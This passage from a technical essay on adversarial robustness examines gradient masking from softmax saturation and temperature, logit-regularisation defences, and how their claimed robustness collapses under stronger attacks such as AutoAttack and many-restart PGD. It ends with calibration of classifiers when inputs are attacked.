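$$\mathrm{DLR}_t = \frac{z_t - z_y}{z_{(1)} - \tfrac{1}{2}\bigl(z_{(3)} + z_{(4)}\bigr)}.$$

The new denominator prevents the loss from becoming constant. With the old denominator, if *t* were the third-ranked class, the numerator would be exactly minus the denominator while the model's answer was right, so the loss would stay at −1 however the image changed.

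Croce and Hein built both cross-entropy and DLR into AutoAttack. Its first two attacks are versions of PGD that start with large steps and halve them when progress stalls. One maximises cross-entropy, and the other runs targeted DLR against nine wrong classes in turn. The third attack, FAB, searches for the smallest change that alters the predicted class. The fourth, Square Attack, tries random changes and uses only the network's outputs, so it needs no gradient. AutoAttack counts an image as broken if any of the four succeeds.

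The table shows five of the CIFAR-10 networks they tested, with a budget of 8/255 or the almost identical 0.031. The first is the adversarially trained network of Mądry et al. The others come from defences published by Atzmon et al., Zhang and Xu, Pang et al., and Xiao et al.

| Network | Unaltered images | PGD variant, cross-entropy | PGD variant, targeted DLR | AutoAttack | Accuracy first claimed |
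|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mądry | 87.1% | 44.8% | 44.3% | 44.0% | 47.0% |
| Atzmon | 81.3% | 79.7% | 41.2% | 40.2% | 43.2% |
| Zhang and Xu | 90.3% | 71.4% | 37.5% | 36.5% | 68.7% |
| Pang | 93.5% | 89.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 31.4% |
| Xiao | 79.3% | 40.0% | 32.3% | 18.5% | 52.4% |

The choice of loss makes almost no difference for Mądry's network. Pang's network looks almost unharmed under the cross-entropy attack, but the DLR attack reduces its accuracy to zero. Croce and Hein restored the gradients of Atzmon's network by dividing its logits, so saturation explains the gap between its results under the two attacks. For the other networks, the gap alone doesn't identify the cause, because other faults can also make a cross-entropy attack fail.

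Across 43 such networks, their PGD variant reduced accuracy to an average of 54.0% with cross-entropy, 49.5% with the Carlini-Wagner loss and 48.5% with DLR. The last two averages are close, but on individual networks the Carlini-Wagner loss left accuracy up to 21 percentage points higher than DLR did, and never more than 5 points lower. DLR also missed adversarial examples on Xiao's network, where Square Attack reduced accuracy to 20.4%, about 12 points lower than DLR did, so a gradient-based attack can fail on that network even with a loss that does not saturate.

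*Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026) describes AutoAttack as the standard tool of RobustBench, the reference benchmark for robust models. Gradient masking is still a problem. *Auto-ART* (2026), a review of robustness testing, cites evidence that even TRADES, a well-established form of adversarial training, can mask gradients at certain settings of its batch size, learning rate and main trade-off parameter.

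### A text classifier that only looked robust

Saturation can also hinder attacks that don't use gradients. Many attacks on text replace words one at a time and measure how the softmax probability changes. If the confidence stays at 99.99% whichever word is replaced, these attacks have little information to guide their choice of replacements.

Raina and colleagues showed this by lowering the temperature of a trained two-class film-review classifier. This could not change any of its answers, so every altered review that fooled the original classifier would also fool the modified version. Yet accuracy under Textfooler, a word-replacement attack, rose from 17.8% to 54.4%.

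The attacker can undo this by recalibrating. They fit their own temperature on labelled reviews by minimising cross-entropy loss, search for adversarial examples on the rescaled classifier, and submit those examples to the original classifier. With this attack, accuracy fell back to 17.8%.

Training can also saturate softmax outputs by accident. A form of adversarial training that had shown promise on images produced text classifiers with nearly 100% confidence. Raina and colleagues traced this to a step that normalises the gradients during training, and found the same overconfidence when they added the step to other methods.

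| Classifier | Original reviews | Average confidence on them | Under Textfooler | Under Textfooler, after recalibration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 89.0% | 97.1% | 17.8% | not needed |
| Same classifier, sharpened | 89.0% | 99.98% | 54.4% | 17.8% |
| Ordinary training, normalised gradients | 88.6% | 99.96% | 47.2% | 18.8% |
| The image method, applied to text | 87.9% | 99.97% | 56.5% | 18.4% |
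| PGD training, normalised gradients | 88.6% | 99.96% | 58.0% | 17.7% |

The fifth column shows almost no gain in the classifier's robustness from the last three methods, although the fourth column alone suggests that they roughly tripled it.

A very high temperature can hide weaknesses too. When Raina and colleagues raised it until the confidence was barely above 50% for every review, accuracy under DeepWordBug, which alters single characters, rose from 20.1% to 32.2%. Fitting a temperature to the labelled reviews did little here, so they had to search for the temperature at which the attack worked best, which brought accuracy down to 22.0%. Searching takes longer than fitting and, against a classifier on someone else's server, requires many similar queries that the owner might notice.

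The same paper proposes high-temperature training as a real defence. The researchers trained classifiers at a temperature of 200, again with normalised gradients, and recalibrated them before attacking. Accuracy rose from 18.8% to 26.8% under Textfooler and from 21.1% to 35.2% under DeepWordBug, but fell by one percentage point on unaltered reviews. Gains under two other attacks were similar or smaller. *Tougher Text, Smarter Models* (2025) also found that higher training temperatures generally helped language classifiers, and settled on a temperature of 10.

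Part of the gain could be genuine, because recalibration removes the simplest form of masking. Raina and colleagues suggest that high-temperature training pushes the logits further apart, so an attack has to shift them more. This explanation is weak, because larger logits alone do not move the decision boundary, and recalibration divides them out again. If the gain is real, training must have changed how the classifier responds to words relative to its margins, which they leave for future work. They also used the simpler recalibration, a single temperature fitted to typical reviews, which may leave other reviews saturated. Searching for the temperature at which the attack does the most damage would have been a harder test.

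### Image networks trained at a temperature of 100

The same doubt applies more strongly to the next study. *Exploring the Impact of Temperature Scaling in Softmax for Classification* (Xuan, Yang and Li, 2025) trained image classifiers at temperatures from 0.1 to 100, then evaluated and attacked them at a temperature of 1. Both attacks had a budget of 8/255. The table gives the accuracy of a ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10.

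| Training temperature | Unaltered images | PGD, 20 steps | Carlini-Wagner attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.3% | 0% | 19.2% |
| 10 | 95.4% | 0.6% | 39.8% |
| 30 | 95.3% | 91.1% | 43.4% |
| 100 | 95.1% | 94.3% | 37.3% |

Xuan and colleagues changed only the temperature in the loss. At a temperature of 100, PGD lowered their network's accuracy by less than one percentage point. The most robust CIFAR-10 network that Croce and Hein tested at the same perturbation budget in 2020 was trained adversarially with extra data, and its accuracy under AutoAttack was 59.5%.

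They attribute the result to the direction of the PGD gradient. They argue that once a network is confident, the gradient has no noticeable component that moves the image away from the correct class. The gradient points towards the wrong classes, weighted by their probabilities, so in practice PGD moves the image towards the most probable wrong class. High-temperature training places an image's features at nearly the same distance from every wrong class, so the gradient doesn't clearly favour any of them, and it is also small.

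They concede that the networks are not robust to targeted attacks, where the attacker supplies the missing direction. They also reject DLR and FAB as tests of untargeted robustness, arguing that both select a wrong class and so are in effect targeted. But an attacker who wants any wrong answer can pick a class and aim at it, so a network that fails against targeted attacks is not robust to untargeted ones either. This limits their claim to PGD on the cross-entropy loss.

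Saturation is a simpler explanation. The networks were trained at a high temperature and attacked at a temperature of 1, and defensive distillation enlarges the logits in the same way. Katzir and Elovici had already tried this shortened version of distillation, with a single network and no teacher, on digits and CIFAR-10. They reported that it matched full distillation in accuracy and resistance to attacks. Xuan and colleagues say that attacking at a temperature of 1 leaves the gradients unattenuated, but it attenuates them when the network's logits are enlarged.

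Xuan and colleagues' explanation also seems to depend on rounding. In exact arithmetic, the weight on the correct class's logit equals all the other weights combined, so it cannot be negligible beside them. It disappears only when the computer rounds the confidence to 1 while the wrong classes' probabilities stay above zero. Equal distances do not guarantee equal weights either. If two wrong classes' logits differ by 0.1 in an ordinary network and the logits grow a hundredfold, the difference becomes 10, and one class gets about 22,000 times the weight of the other. Xuan and colleagues rescaled the distances in each network to a common range before comparing them, so their comparison does not show this growth.

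Two further observations fit masking. Under PGD, the logits of the high-temperature networks hardly changed, which would be expected if the attack had stalled near its starting point. Robustness to PGD also jumped from 0.6% at a temperature of 10 to 91.1% at 30, while accuracy on unaltered images stayed the same and accuracy under the Carlini-Wagner attack rose by less than four points. An attack that runs into a rounding limit would produce such a jump. However, the paper does not report the networks' margins, and the logits probably grew less than proportionally with temperature, since otherwise the rounding limit should have hindered PGD at 10 as well.

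The 37.3% accuracy under the Carlini-Wagner attack is not a reliable estimate of robustness either, only an upper bound. On the ordinary network, this attack left 19.2% of images correctly classified while PGD left none, so the researchers' version of it was clearly weak. They write that both attacks used the standard cross-entropy loss. The Carlini-Wagner attack was designed to avoid that loss, so using it would be odd and might explain the weakness. The rise from 19.2% to 37.3% may reflect how well a weak attack works against larger logits.

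No published re-evaluation of these networks appears to exist, so the masking explanation is an inference from the arithmetic and the earlier cases. An easy test would be to divide the logits by 100 and run the same 20 steps of PGD, or to run AutoAttack. If accuracy stayed near 94%, the masking explanation would be wrong.

Xuan and colleagues also combined a high temperature with adversarial training, and this smaller result is more believable. They applied the temperature only to the loss on unaltered images and kept it at 1 for the adversarial ones. At a temperature of 70, accuracy under PGD rose from 42.6% to 49.2%, while accuracy on unaltered images fell from 85.7% to 84.3%. The adversarial part of the loss penalises very large logits when the network misclassifies an attacked image, which should limit saturation. But they again tested only PGD. AutoAttack lowered the claimed accuracy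 of another defence that Croce and Hein tested by 11.5 points, so the 6.6-point gain here could also disappear under a stronger attack.

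## What happens when training penalises large logits

Very large logits can stop an attack without making a network more robust. Other researchers have instead trained networks to keep their logits, or the differences between them, small. These methods, called logit regularisation, lower a network's confidence, and several papers claim that they also protect the network against attacks. The claim matters because adversarial training with a strong attack can take 10 to 100 times as long as ordinary training, according to Shafahi and colleagues, while a penalty on the logits adds almost no time.

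### Label smoothing and its target margin

Ordinary training sets a target probability of 1 for the right class and 0 for all others. Label smoothing takes a share α of this target and spreads it evenly over all *K* classes. The targets become

$$q_y = 1 - \alpha + \frac{\alpha}{K}, \qquad q_k = \frac{\alpha}{K} \;\; (k \neq y).$$

The cross-entropy loss is now −Σ *q*_k ln *p*_k, and its gradient with respect to each logit is *p*_k − *q*_k. This is zero when the softmax output equals the targets. Since the odds between two classes are *e* to the power of the difference between their logits, the targets fix the best margin:

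$$m = \ln \frac{q_y}{q_k} = \ln\!\left(1 + \frac{K(1-\alpha)}{\alpha}\right).$$

If the margin grows beyond this value, the gradient reverses and pulls it back. The table gives the targets for ten classes.

| Smoothing α | Target for the right class | Target for each wrong class | Best margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.91 | 0.01 | 4.5 |
| 0.75 | 0.325 | 0.075 | 1.5 |
| 0.95 | 0.145 | 0.095 | 0.4 |

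Some papers spread the share over the wrong classes only, which gives slightly smaller margins. With ten classes and a smoothing of 0.75, the best margin is then 1.1. Summers and Dinneen (2019), in *Improved Adversarial Robustness via Logit Regularization Methods*, trained a CIFAR-10 network this way. Its logits covered a range of about 1.2, close to the target margin, compared with about 20 without smoothing.

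### Squeezing and pairing

Label smoothing limits only the differences between logits. Logit squeezing penalises the logits themselves, for example with the loss

$$L + \frac{\lambda}{2}\sum_k z_k^2,$$

where *L* is the usual cross-entropy. Kanai, Yamada and colleagues (2020), in *Constraining Logits by Bounded Function for Adversarial Robustness*, show that on an image the network can fit freely, this loss is lowest when the right class's logit is (1 − *p*_y)/λ and every other logit is −*p*_k/λ. These logits add up to zero, so squeezing also fixes their common level, which softmax ignores. Solving the equations for ten classes and λ = 0.5 gives a margin of 1.5 and a confidence of 33%, almost exactly what a smoothing of 0.75 asks for. With λ = 0.01, the margin is 5.2 and the confidence 95%.

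The idea of squeezing came out of experiments with logit pairing by Kannan, Kurakin and Goodfellow (2018), in *Adversarial Logit Pairing*. Logit pairing adds a penalty on the squared distance between the logits of two images. In adversarial logit pairing, these are a training image *x* and its adversarial version *x′*:

$$L_{\text{adv}} + \lambda\,\lVert z(x) - z(x') \rVert^2.$$

*L*_adv is the adversarial training loss. It trains the network to give both images the same label, but contains no information that they are nearly the same image. The pairing term is meant to add that information.

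As a control, Kannan and colleagues also paired random unaltered images, which usually belonged to different classes. This "clean" logit pairing seemed to make networks for handwritten digits and house numbers highly robust, although there is no obvious reason to want similar logits for a 3 and an 8. They suspected the pairing worked by making the logits smaller, so they tried penalising logit size directly.

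The algebra supports their suspicion. The average squared distance between two independent draws of a quantity is twice its variance, so clean pairing penalises how much each logit varies from image to image. Summers and Dinneen found a similar effect hidden in adversarial pairing, because

$$\lVert z - z' \rVert^2 = \lVert z \rVert^2 + \lVert z' \rVert^2 - 2\,z \cdot z'.$$

The first two terms are logit squeezing, and only the third rewards agreement between the two images. On CIFAR-10, pairing cut the variance of the logits from 8.31 to 4.02. When Summers and Dinneen added squeezing alone to adversarial training, robust accuracy rose by slightly more than half as much as it had with pairing. Adding squeezing to pairing made the results worse.

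### Bounded and normalised logits

A network can also have a hard limit on its logits. Kanai and colleagues first tried passing each raw score through γ tanh(*z*), which keeps the logits between −γ and γ, but this did not improve robustness. Because tanh approaches its limits without reaching them, minimising cross-entropy still pushes the raw scores towards infinity. Tanh also preserves the order of the raw scores, so the class with the largest one is still the predicted class, and an attacker has to overcome the same differences as before.

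They therefore designed a function with a peak:

$$g(z) = 2\bigl[\sigma(z) + z\,\sigma(z)(1 - \sigma(z))\bigr] - 1, \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}.$$

The function *g*(*z*) rises to about 1.2 at *z* = 2.4 and then falls back towards 1. Negative *z* gives the same values with the sign reversed. If the network uses γ*g*(*z*) as its logits, the best raw scores are finite, at 2.4 for the right class and −2.4 for the others, and the best margin between logits is about 2.4γ. When Kanai and colleagues let training choose γ, γ grew large and the function no longer improved robustness.

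Logit normalisation, which Wei, Xie and colleagues (2022) introduced in *Mitigating Neural Network Overconfidence with Logit Normalization*, removes the incentive for logits to grow. The training loss divides the logits by their Euclidean length and a fixed constant τ:

$$L = -\ln \frac{e^{z_y/(\tau \lVert z \rVert)}}{\sum_k e^{z_k/(\tau \lVert z \rVert)}}.$$

Logits of 8, 4 and 2 now give the same loss as logits of 4, 2 and 1. In effect, each image has its own temperature, τ‖*z*‖.

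Wei and colleagues prove that this loss cannot fall below ln(1 + (*K* − 1)e^(−2/τ)), or 0.80 for ten classes and τ = 1. The real minimum is higher, at 1.42, because a vector of length 1 with ten entries can have one entry at most 1.05 above all the others. A high minimum makes training difficult, so they use a small τ, 0.04 for CIFAR-10. The margin inside the loss can then be as large as 26. Logit normalisation therefore allows high confidence during training. Confidence is lower afterwards, when softmax is applied to the raw logits, because training has not pushed them to grow.

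The method is meant to detect images that belong to none of the classes. Wei and colleagues set a confidence threshold that accepted 95% of CIFAR-10 test images and counted how many images from six other datasets also passed. The average share that passed fell from 49.5% with ordinary cross-entropy to 15.7% with their method. Nobody had optimised those images to pass, so this result is not evidence about attacks. *How to Fix a Broken Confidence Estimator* (2023) distinguishes this method from dividing the logits by a norm after training, which can help to find likely mistakes. Dividing after training multiplies all of an image's logits by the same positive number, so it cannot change any label, and an attacker who only wants a wrong label can ignore it.

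### Why smaller logits are not enough

Shafahi and colleagues' estimate of the smallest change that flips a label, the logit difference divided by the gradient gap, shows what a logit penalty would have to achieve. It follows from treating the logits as linear near the image. If an attacker adds a small change δ, the difference between the right class's logit *z*_y and a rival's logit *z*_j becomes

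$$(z_y - z_j) + \delta \cdot (\nabla_x z_y - \nabla_x z_j).$$

If no pixel may change by more than ε, the worst δ moves each pixel by ε against the sign of the gradient difference. This reduces the logit difference by ε times the gradient gap, and the label flips when the reduction equals the original difference.

Shrinking every logit by the same factor leaves this ratio unchanged, just as doubling them did for the cat photograph. Dividing that photograph's logits by ten lowers the confidence from 84% to 39%, but a change of 6.6/255 still switches the prediction from cat to dog.

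A penalty therefore helps only if it shrinks the gradient gap by a larger factor than it shrinks the margin. It could do so by making both gradients smaller, or by aligning them, so that any change to the image that lowers the correct class's logit also lowers the competing class's logit. But none of the penalties above contains a gradient with respect to the pixels, so any such effect would be indirect.

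Kanai and colleagues offer a theoretical reason to expect that penalising large logits improves robustness. Cross-entropy is lowest at infinite logits, which would have to change infinitely fast between two images with different labels. Any limit on the network's steepness therefore requires finite logits. They concede that the margins would be infinite too, which seems to me to remove most of the argument's force, because robustness depends on the ratio of margin to steepness.

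They also found that their bounded function reduced the average norm of a ResNet-18's convolution layers, one measure of steepness, from 19.6 to 11.2. This is also weak evidence, because residual networks normally rescale the output of each convolution, which can undo the effect of smaller weights.

### The logits of adversarially trained networks

Interest in small logits comes partly from how adversarial training affects them. Shafahi and colleagues found that it shrank the margins on both handwritten digits and CIFAR-10, although they had expected it to enlarge them. The gradient gaps shrank much more, so the ratio of margin to gradient gap rose. They attribute the smaller margins to cross-entropy, because an adversarially trained network still misclassifies many attacked training images, and large logits on those images would increase the loss. The small margins may therefore be a by-product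 of the remaining errors, in which case training a network to have small margins would not necessarily make it robust.

*Understanding the Logit Distributions of Adversarially-Trained Deep Neural Networks* (Seguin, Ndirango and colleagues, 2021) compared the logits of ordinary and adversarially trained ResNet-18s on CIFAR-10. The first two attacks of AutoAttack reduced the ordinary networks' accuracy from 94.5% to zero and the adversarially trained networks' accuracy from 74.0% to 41.5%. The adversarially trained networks' logit margins clustered near zero, and few were above five.

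Yet within an adversarially trained network, images with large margins were the most likely to still be classified correctly after an attack. Margins roughly indicate distance from the decision boundary within one network, but not between networks whose logits change at different rates as the input changes. Late in training, the adversarially trained networks developed large top logits on their training images and remained robust, so robustness does not require small logits on those images.

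Ordinary and adversarially trained networks were also confident about different images. Seguin and colleagues ranked the test images of each class by confidence. On average, the positions of 11.8% of images differed by more than half the length of the ranking between an ordinary and an adversarially trained network, compared with about 1.1% between two adversarially trained ones. The adversarially trained networks were more confident about objects on plain backgrounds.

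Seguin and colleagues also tested whether logits alone can pass on robustness. They trained a new network on unaltered images to reproduce the logits of an adversarially trained one, and it acquired some of the robustness. Keeping the highest logits but shuffling the others, or replacing them with their average, could weaken the new network's robustness or remove it entirely. Label smoothing gives every image the same target margin and treats all wrong classes alike, so it discards the information that these changes removed. Seguin and colleagues conclude that simple logit regularisers are unlikely to produce robust networks.

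### Adding noise to the training images

Shafahi and colleagues nevertheless reported strong results when they combined the penalties with adding random Gaussian noise to the pixels of every training image. The table shows results for their digit networks under 40 steps of PGD with a budget of 0.3. The noise, where used, had a standard deviation of 0.5.

| Training | Unaltered digits | Under PGD |
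|---|---|---|
| Smoothing of 0.2, no noise | 99.4% | 0.0% |
| Squeezing with weight 2, no noise | 64.1% | 0.0% |
| Noise alone | 99.1% | 11.2% |
| Smoothing of 0.2, with noise | 99.2% | 76.8% |
| Squeezing with weight 0.5, with noise | 99.2% | 72.4% |
| Squeezing with weight 2, with noise | 99.2% | 79.1% |
| Adversarial training | 98.8% | 93.2% |

The second row is a poor test of squeezing, because that network could not reliably recognise unaltered digits. The first row is more convincing, because label smoothing gave no protection even though it left accuracy on unaltered digits intact. It reduced the gradient gap in their measurements, but the margin collapsed too, as the ratio predicts for a change that mostly rescales the logits.

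The gradient gap fell much further with noise, and with logit squeezing the margin even grew. Shafahi and colleagues suggest that without noise the penalties affect only the training images, while adversarial images lie close to them. Noise spreads the effect into the surrounding region.

They made a stronger claim for CIFAR-10, reporting that a network trained with heavy squeezing and noise was more accurate under attack than the adversarially trained network of Mądry and colleagues. Under 20 steps of PGD, its accuracy was 52.3% compared with 45.8% on the cross-entropy loss, and 49.7% compared with 46.9% on the Carlini-Wagner loss. It was also more accurate on unaltered images, at 90.5% compared with 87.3%, and took much less time to train.

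Summers and Dinneen reported that label smoothing alone, without noise or adversarial examples, gave a CIFAR-10 network 41.7% accuracy under ten steps of PGD, compared with zero for ordinary training and 46.1% for adversarial training.

### The same defences under stronger attacks

These accuracies are only upper bounds, and several turned out to be very loose. The best-known case is adversarial logit pairing on ImageNet. Kannan and colleagues reported 27.9% accuracy under targeted attacks with a budget of 16/255, compared with 3.9% for adversarial training alone. Engstrom, Ilyas and Athalye (2018), in *Evaluating and Understanding the Robustness of Adversarial Logit Pairing*, attacked the released model with up to 1,000 steps of PGD, whereas Kannan and colleagues had used at most ten. Accuracy fell to 0.6%, and the model predicted the attacker's target class on 98.6% of images. Untargeted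 attacks reduced accuracy to 0.1%. Kannan and colleagues accepted the result but said that their published figures came from other, unreleased models, so the re-evaluation does not strictly refute those figures.

Mosbach, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2018), in *Logit Pairing Methods Can Fool Gradient-Based Attacks*, covered more methods and datasets. They searched for the most damaging number and size of PGD steps, and repeated the attack from many random starting points, up to 10,000 for digits and 100 for CIFAR-10. The table shows their results and those of the other papers, but budgets differ between papers, so only the two accuracies within a row are directly comparable.

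| Training and dataset | Tested by | Weaker attack | Stronger attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean pairing, digits | Mosbach and colleagues | 62.4% | 4.1% |
| Squeezing, digits | Mosbach and colleagues | 70.6% | 5.0% |
| Adversarial training, digits | Mosbach and colleagues | 95.2% | 88.0% |
| Clean pairing, CIFAR-10 | Mosbach and colleagues | 2.8% | 0.0% |
| Squeezing, CIFAR-10 | Mosbach and colleagues | 27.0% | 1.7% |
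| Adversarial pairing, Tiny-ImageNet | Mosbach and colleagues | 31.8% | 3.6% |
| Smoothing, CIFAR-10 | Summers and Dinneen | 41.7% | 7.2% |
| Adversarial training, CIFAR-10 | Summers and Dinneen | 46.1% | 45.2% |
| Heavy squeezing with noise, CIFAR-10 | Shafahi and colleagues | 52.3% | 40.9% |

Mosbach and colleagues trained the squeezed digit network with noise of the same standard deviation as in the noise experiments, 0.5, and a squeezing weight of 0.5. Under the usual 40 steps of PGD, its accuracy was 70.6%, close to the 72.4% that Shafahi and colleagues measured. The two groups may have defined the penalties slightly differently, but the similar results suggest that the 72% in the earlier table would also have collapsed under a stronger attack.

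The last row comes from Shafahi and colleagues' own check, in which they increased the number of PGD steps from 20 to 1,000. They describe the resulting drop of about 11 percentage points as slight, but admit that the squeezed network was then less robust than the adversarially trained one. The squeezed network could still have some real robustness, but they report only nine restarts for it, far fewer than Mosbach and colleagues used.

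Their CIFAR-10 network with smoothing of 0.9 and noise is a clearer warning. Its accuracy was 33.9% under 20 steps of PGD but 2.0% under FGSM, which takes a single step. Unless this is a misprint, FGSM found adversarial examples for more than nine in ten of the images on which PGD had failed, so the PGD figure reflects a failure of the attack.

This is gradient masking caused by the shape of the loss around the image, where Mosbach and colleagues found many local maxima at which PGD can get stuck. The saturation described earlier is not the cause, because small logits keep softmax well away from 0 and 1. The loss gradient therefore does not round to zero, and switching to a loss on logit differences helps only a little. With ten classes, a cross-entropy loss above 2.3 guarantees a wrong answer, because the right class then has a probability below 10% and some other class must have more. For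 some digits, PGD raised the loss above 2.3 only from a favourable starting point.

The ratio of margin to gradient gap cannot detect such a problem, because it uses only the slope at the image. If the network is flat there but steep a short distance away, the estimated distance to the boundary is much too long. Summers and Dinneen found that a smoothing of 0.01 raised accuracy under FGSM from 6.1% to 38.3%, while accuracy under PGD improved much more gradually. This would fit a network that becomes flat very close to the images, though they say they cannot explain the result.

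Label smoothing also failed on other datasets, even when the attack was not especially strong. A 20-step PGD attack reduced the accuracy of models trained with label smoothing to 0.2% on CIFAR-100 and 1.3% on a dataset of house numbers.

Kanai and colleagues dispute that masking is the whole explanation. They tested their networks with Square Attack, the gradient-free random search in AutoAttack. Under this attack, a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 without adversarial training had an accuracy of 0.3%. Squeezing raised this to 20.1%, smoothing to 27.6% and the bounded function to 31.7%. The penalties therefore make adversarial examples harder to find by random search, but a search limited to 5,000 queries may miss many of them.

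A network can also withstand an attack that doesn't use exact gradients and still not be robust. Mosbach and colleagues also used SPSA, which estimates the gradient from the network's outputs on slightly altered images. The squeezed digit network had 54.1% accuracy under SPSA but only 5.0% under PGD with restarts.

### Penalties combined with adversarial training

Adding a logit penalty to adversarial training is a more modest proposal, because the network's robustness does not depend entirely on the penalty. The measured gains are small. Mosbach and colleagues found that adversarial pairing raised CIFAR-10 accuracy under their strongest attack from 7.3% to 10.5% when half of the training images were adversarial, but lowered it from 6.7% to 6.4% when all of them were. On digits, accuracy rose by 1.7 percentage points in the first case and fell by 2.3 in the second.

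Summers and Dinneen combined adversarial training with mild label smoothing, a penalty on the logits, a separate pairing term and mixup, which trains on blends of two images and their labels. The table shows the results on CIFAR-10 with a budget of 0.03.

| Training | Unaltered images | PGD, 20 steps | PGD, 1,000 steps | SPSA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label smoothing alone | 86.9% | 34.4% | 7.2% | 8.9% |
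| Adversarial training | 75.8% | 45.3% | 45.2% | 45.4% |
| Adversarial pairing | 74.0% | 48.5% | 48.3% | 46.1% |
| All methods combined | 68.5% | 51.0% | 51.1% | 47.9% |

The combination withstood 1,000 steps of PGD, but under SPSA its advantage over adversarial training shrank from 5.9 points to 2.5. Summers and Dinneen conclude that it probably masks gradients in a way that extra PGD steps do not reveal, and that the remaining gain is real. The combination also lowered accuracy on unaltered images by 7.3 points. Adversarial training alone can often trade accuracy on unaltered images for accuracy on adversarial ones, so a fair comparison would need an adversarially trained network that was equally accurate on unaltered images.

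Kanai and colleagues found similarly small differences. For an adversarially trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, their bounded function raised accuracy under SPSA from 56.6% to 58.7% but lowered it under Square Attack from 54.5% to 53.8%. Squeezing and smoothing changed accuracy under either attack by no more than 1.1 points. For these tests, they trained one network at each setting and chose the best setting separately for each attack, so differences of this size could be due to chance.

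Recent papers still use logit penalties. *Standard-Deviation-Inspired Regularization for Improving Adversarial Robustness* (2024) proposes a new one and reports gains against various attacks, while acknowledging the criticism that earlier methods only obscured the gradients. In *Neural Uncertainty Principle* (2026), Zhang, Lou and colleagues train without adversarial examples. They mainly mask the parts of each training image where the pixel values and the loss gradient interact most strongly, and add a logit penalty to help against attacks on the class scores. They report better robustness but present both interventions mainly as tests of a theory about why networks are fragile, rather than as a complete defence.

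Few results seem to isolate the effect of a logit penalty under the full AutoAttack suite. *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) attributes AutoAttack's popularity to its fixed settings, automatic convergence checks and variety of attacks, which would make it a good first test here. The test should compare two networks with the same adversarial training, one with the penalty and one without. A small advantage for the penalised network would still need checking with many more random starts, because the squeezed digit network had 39.0% accuracy after 200 large PGD steps from a single start and fell to 5.0% only with the 10,000 restarts.

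## Calibration when inputs are attacked

Penalties on the logits lower a network's confidence, but low confidence is useful only if it matches how often the network is right. An attack usually makes the network wrong more often, so confidence that was accurate on ordinary images can be far too high on attacked ones.

### Measuring calibration

In a calibrated classifier, confidence matches accuracy at every level *p*:

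$$P(\text{right} \mid \text{confidence} = p) = p.$$

Few inputs share exactly the same confidence, so the expected calibration error (ECE) mentioned earlier compares accuracy with average confidence in each bin:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{N}\,\bigl|\text{acc}_b - \text{conf}_b\bigr|.$$

Here *n*_b is the number of inputs in bin *b* and *N* is the total. The table shows an invented worked example with 1,000 images.

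| Confidence bin | Images | Average confidence | Accuracy | Gap | Gap × share of images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50–70% | 100 | 60% | 66% | 6 points | 0.6 |
| 70–90% | 200 | 82% | 75% | 7 points | 1.4 |
| 90–100% | 700 | 99% | 95% | 4 points | 2.8 |

The ECE is 0.6 + 1.4 + 2.8, or 4.8%. Over all the images, the average confidence is 91.7% and the accuracy is 88.1%. The difference is only 3.6 points because the classifier's underconfidence in the first bin partly offsets its overconfidence in the other two. The ECE is always at least as large as this overall difference.

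Calibration depends on the distribution of inputs as well as the classifier, because both accuracy and average confidence vary with the images the evaluator uses. If an attacker altered every test image so that the classifier got them all wrong with 99% confidence, the expected calibration error (ECE) would be 99%, even though the classifier had not changed.

### A few attacks among ordinary inputs

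In practice, attacked inputs may be mixed with ordinary ones. Suppose a classifier is right on 99% of the ordinary inputs to which it gives 99% confidence. If 5% of all the inputs with that confidence are successful attacks, the accuracy among them is

$$0.95 \times 0.99 + 0.05 \times 0 = 0.94.$$

A user who trusts the 99% confidence now gets about six errors per hundred predictions instead of one. If every input is a successful attack, accuracy is 0% while confidence is still 99%.

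Attacks can make up a larger or smaller share of the inputs at a given confidence than of all inputs. If 2% of all inputs are attacks, and every attack reaches 99% confidence but only 40% of ordinary inputs do, then attacks make up 0.02/(0.02 + 0.98 × 0.4), or about 5%, of the inputs at that level. An attacker who stops at the decision boundary would lower the accuracy among inputs with a confidence near 50% instead. The attacker can therefore choose the level at which the confidence becomes misleading, and can also change the confidence without changing the label.

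### Why a fitted temperature does not repair this

The usual repair, temperature scaling, is the fit described earlier: an engineer picks the temperature with the lowest cross-entropy loss on labelled images from outside the training set. For a two-class network with margin *m*_i on image *i*, the loss is lowest when

$$\sum_i m_i\,(r_i - p_i) = 0,$$

where *r*_i is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong, and *p*_i is the confidence after scaling. Confidence then matches accuracy on average, with more weight on images that have large margins. The match holds for the images used in the fit, and for others like them.

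In a two-class network, an attacked image and an ordinary one with the same margin get the same confidence at every temperature, so fitting the temperature can at best give a compromise between them. In the next table, every input has a margin of 4.6, which gives a confidence of 99%, and the classifier is right on 99% of the ordinary inputs.

| Share of inputs that are successful attacks | Accuracy | Temperature at which confidence equals accuracy |
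|---|---|---|
| 0% | 99% | 1.0 |
| 5% | 94% | 1.7 |
| 10% | 89% | 2.2 |
| 25% | 74% | 4.3 |
| 50% | 49.5% | none |
| 100% | 0% | none |

An engineer who knew that attacks would make up 5% of inputs could set the temperature to 1.7. At that setting, confidence would be 94% and accuracy 99% on a day without attacks. If attacks rose to 25% of inputs, confidence would exceed accuracy by 20 points. In the last two rows, no temperature can make confidence match accuracy, because the confidence of a classifier with *K* classes cannot fall below 1/*K*.

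The kind of attack matters as well as its frequency. In Kalita and Singh's test with a budget of 8/255, attacked images nearly always had higher confidence than unaltered ones. Where high confidence is a sign of error, the correct adjustment would reverse the order of the confidences, which no positive temperature can do with two classes. An attacker can also respond to a new temperature by producing examples with different margins. Fitting on attacked images therefore requires a forecast of how often attackers will succeed and by what method, and attackers have an incentive to make that forecast wrong.

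Calibration measured under attack can also reflect how well the attack searched. Raina and colleagues changed the temperature of their film-review classifier and attacked each version with PWWS, another word-replacement method. The gaps below are the differences between average confidence and accuracy. Assuming the averages cover the whole attacked test set, these gaps are lower bounds on the ECE.

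| Version | Accuracy, original reviews | Confidence | Gap | Accuracy under PWWS | Confidence | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 89.0% | 97.1% | 8 points | 20.4% | 86.0% | 66 points |
| Very low temperature | 89.0% | 99.98% | 11 points | 59.3% | 99.95% | 41 points |
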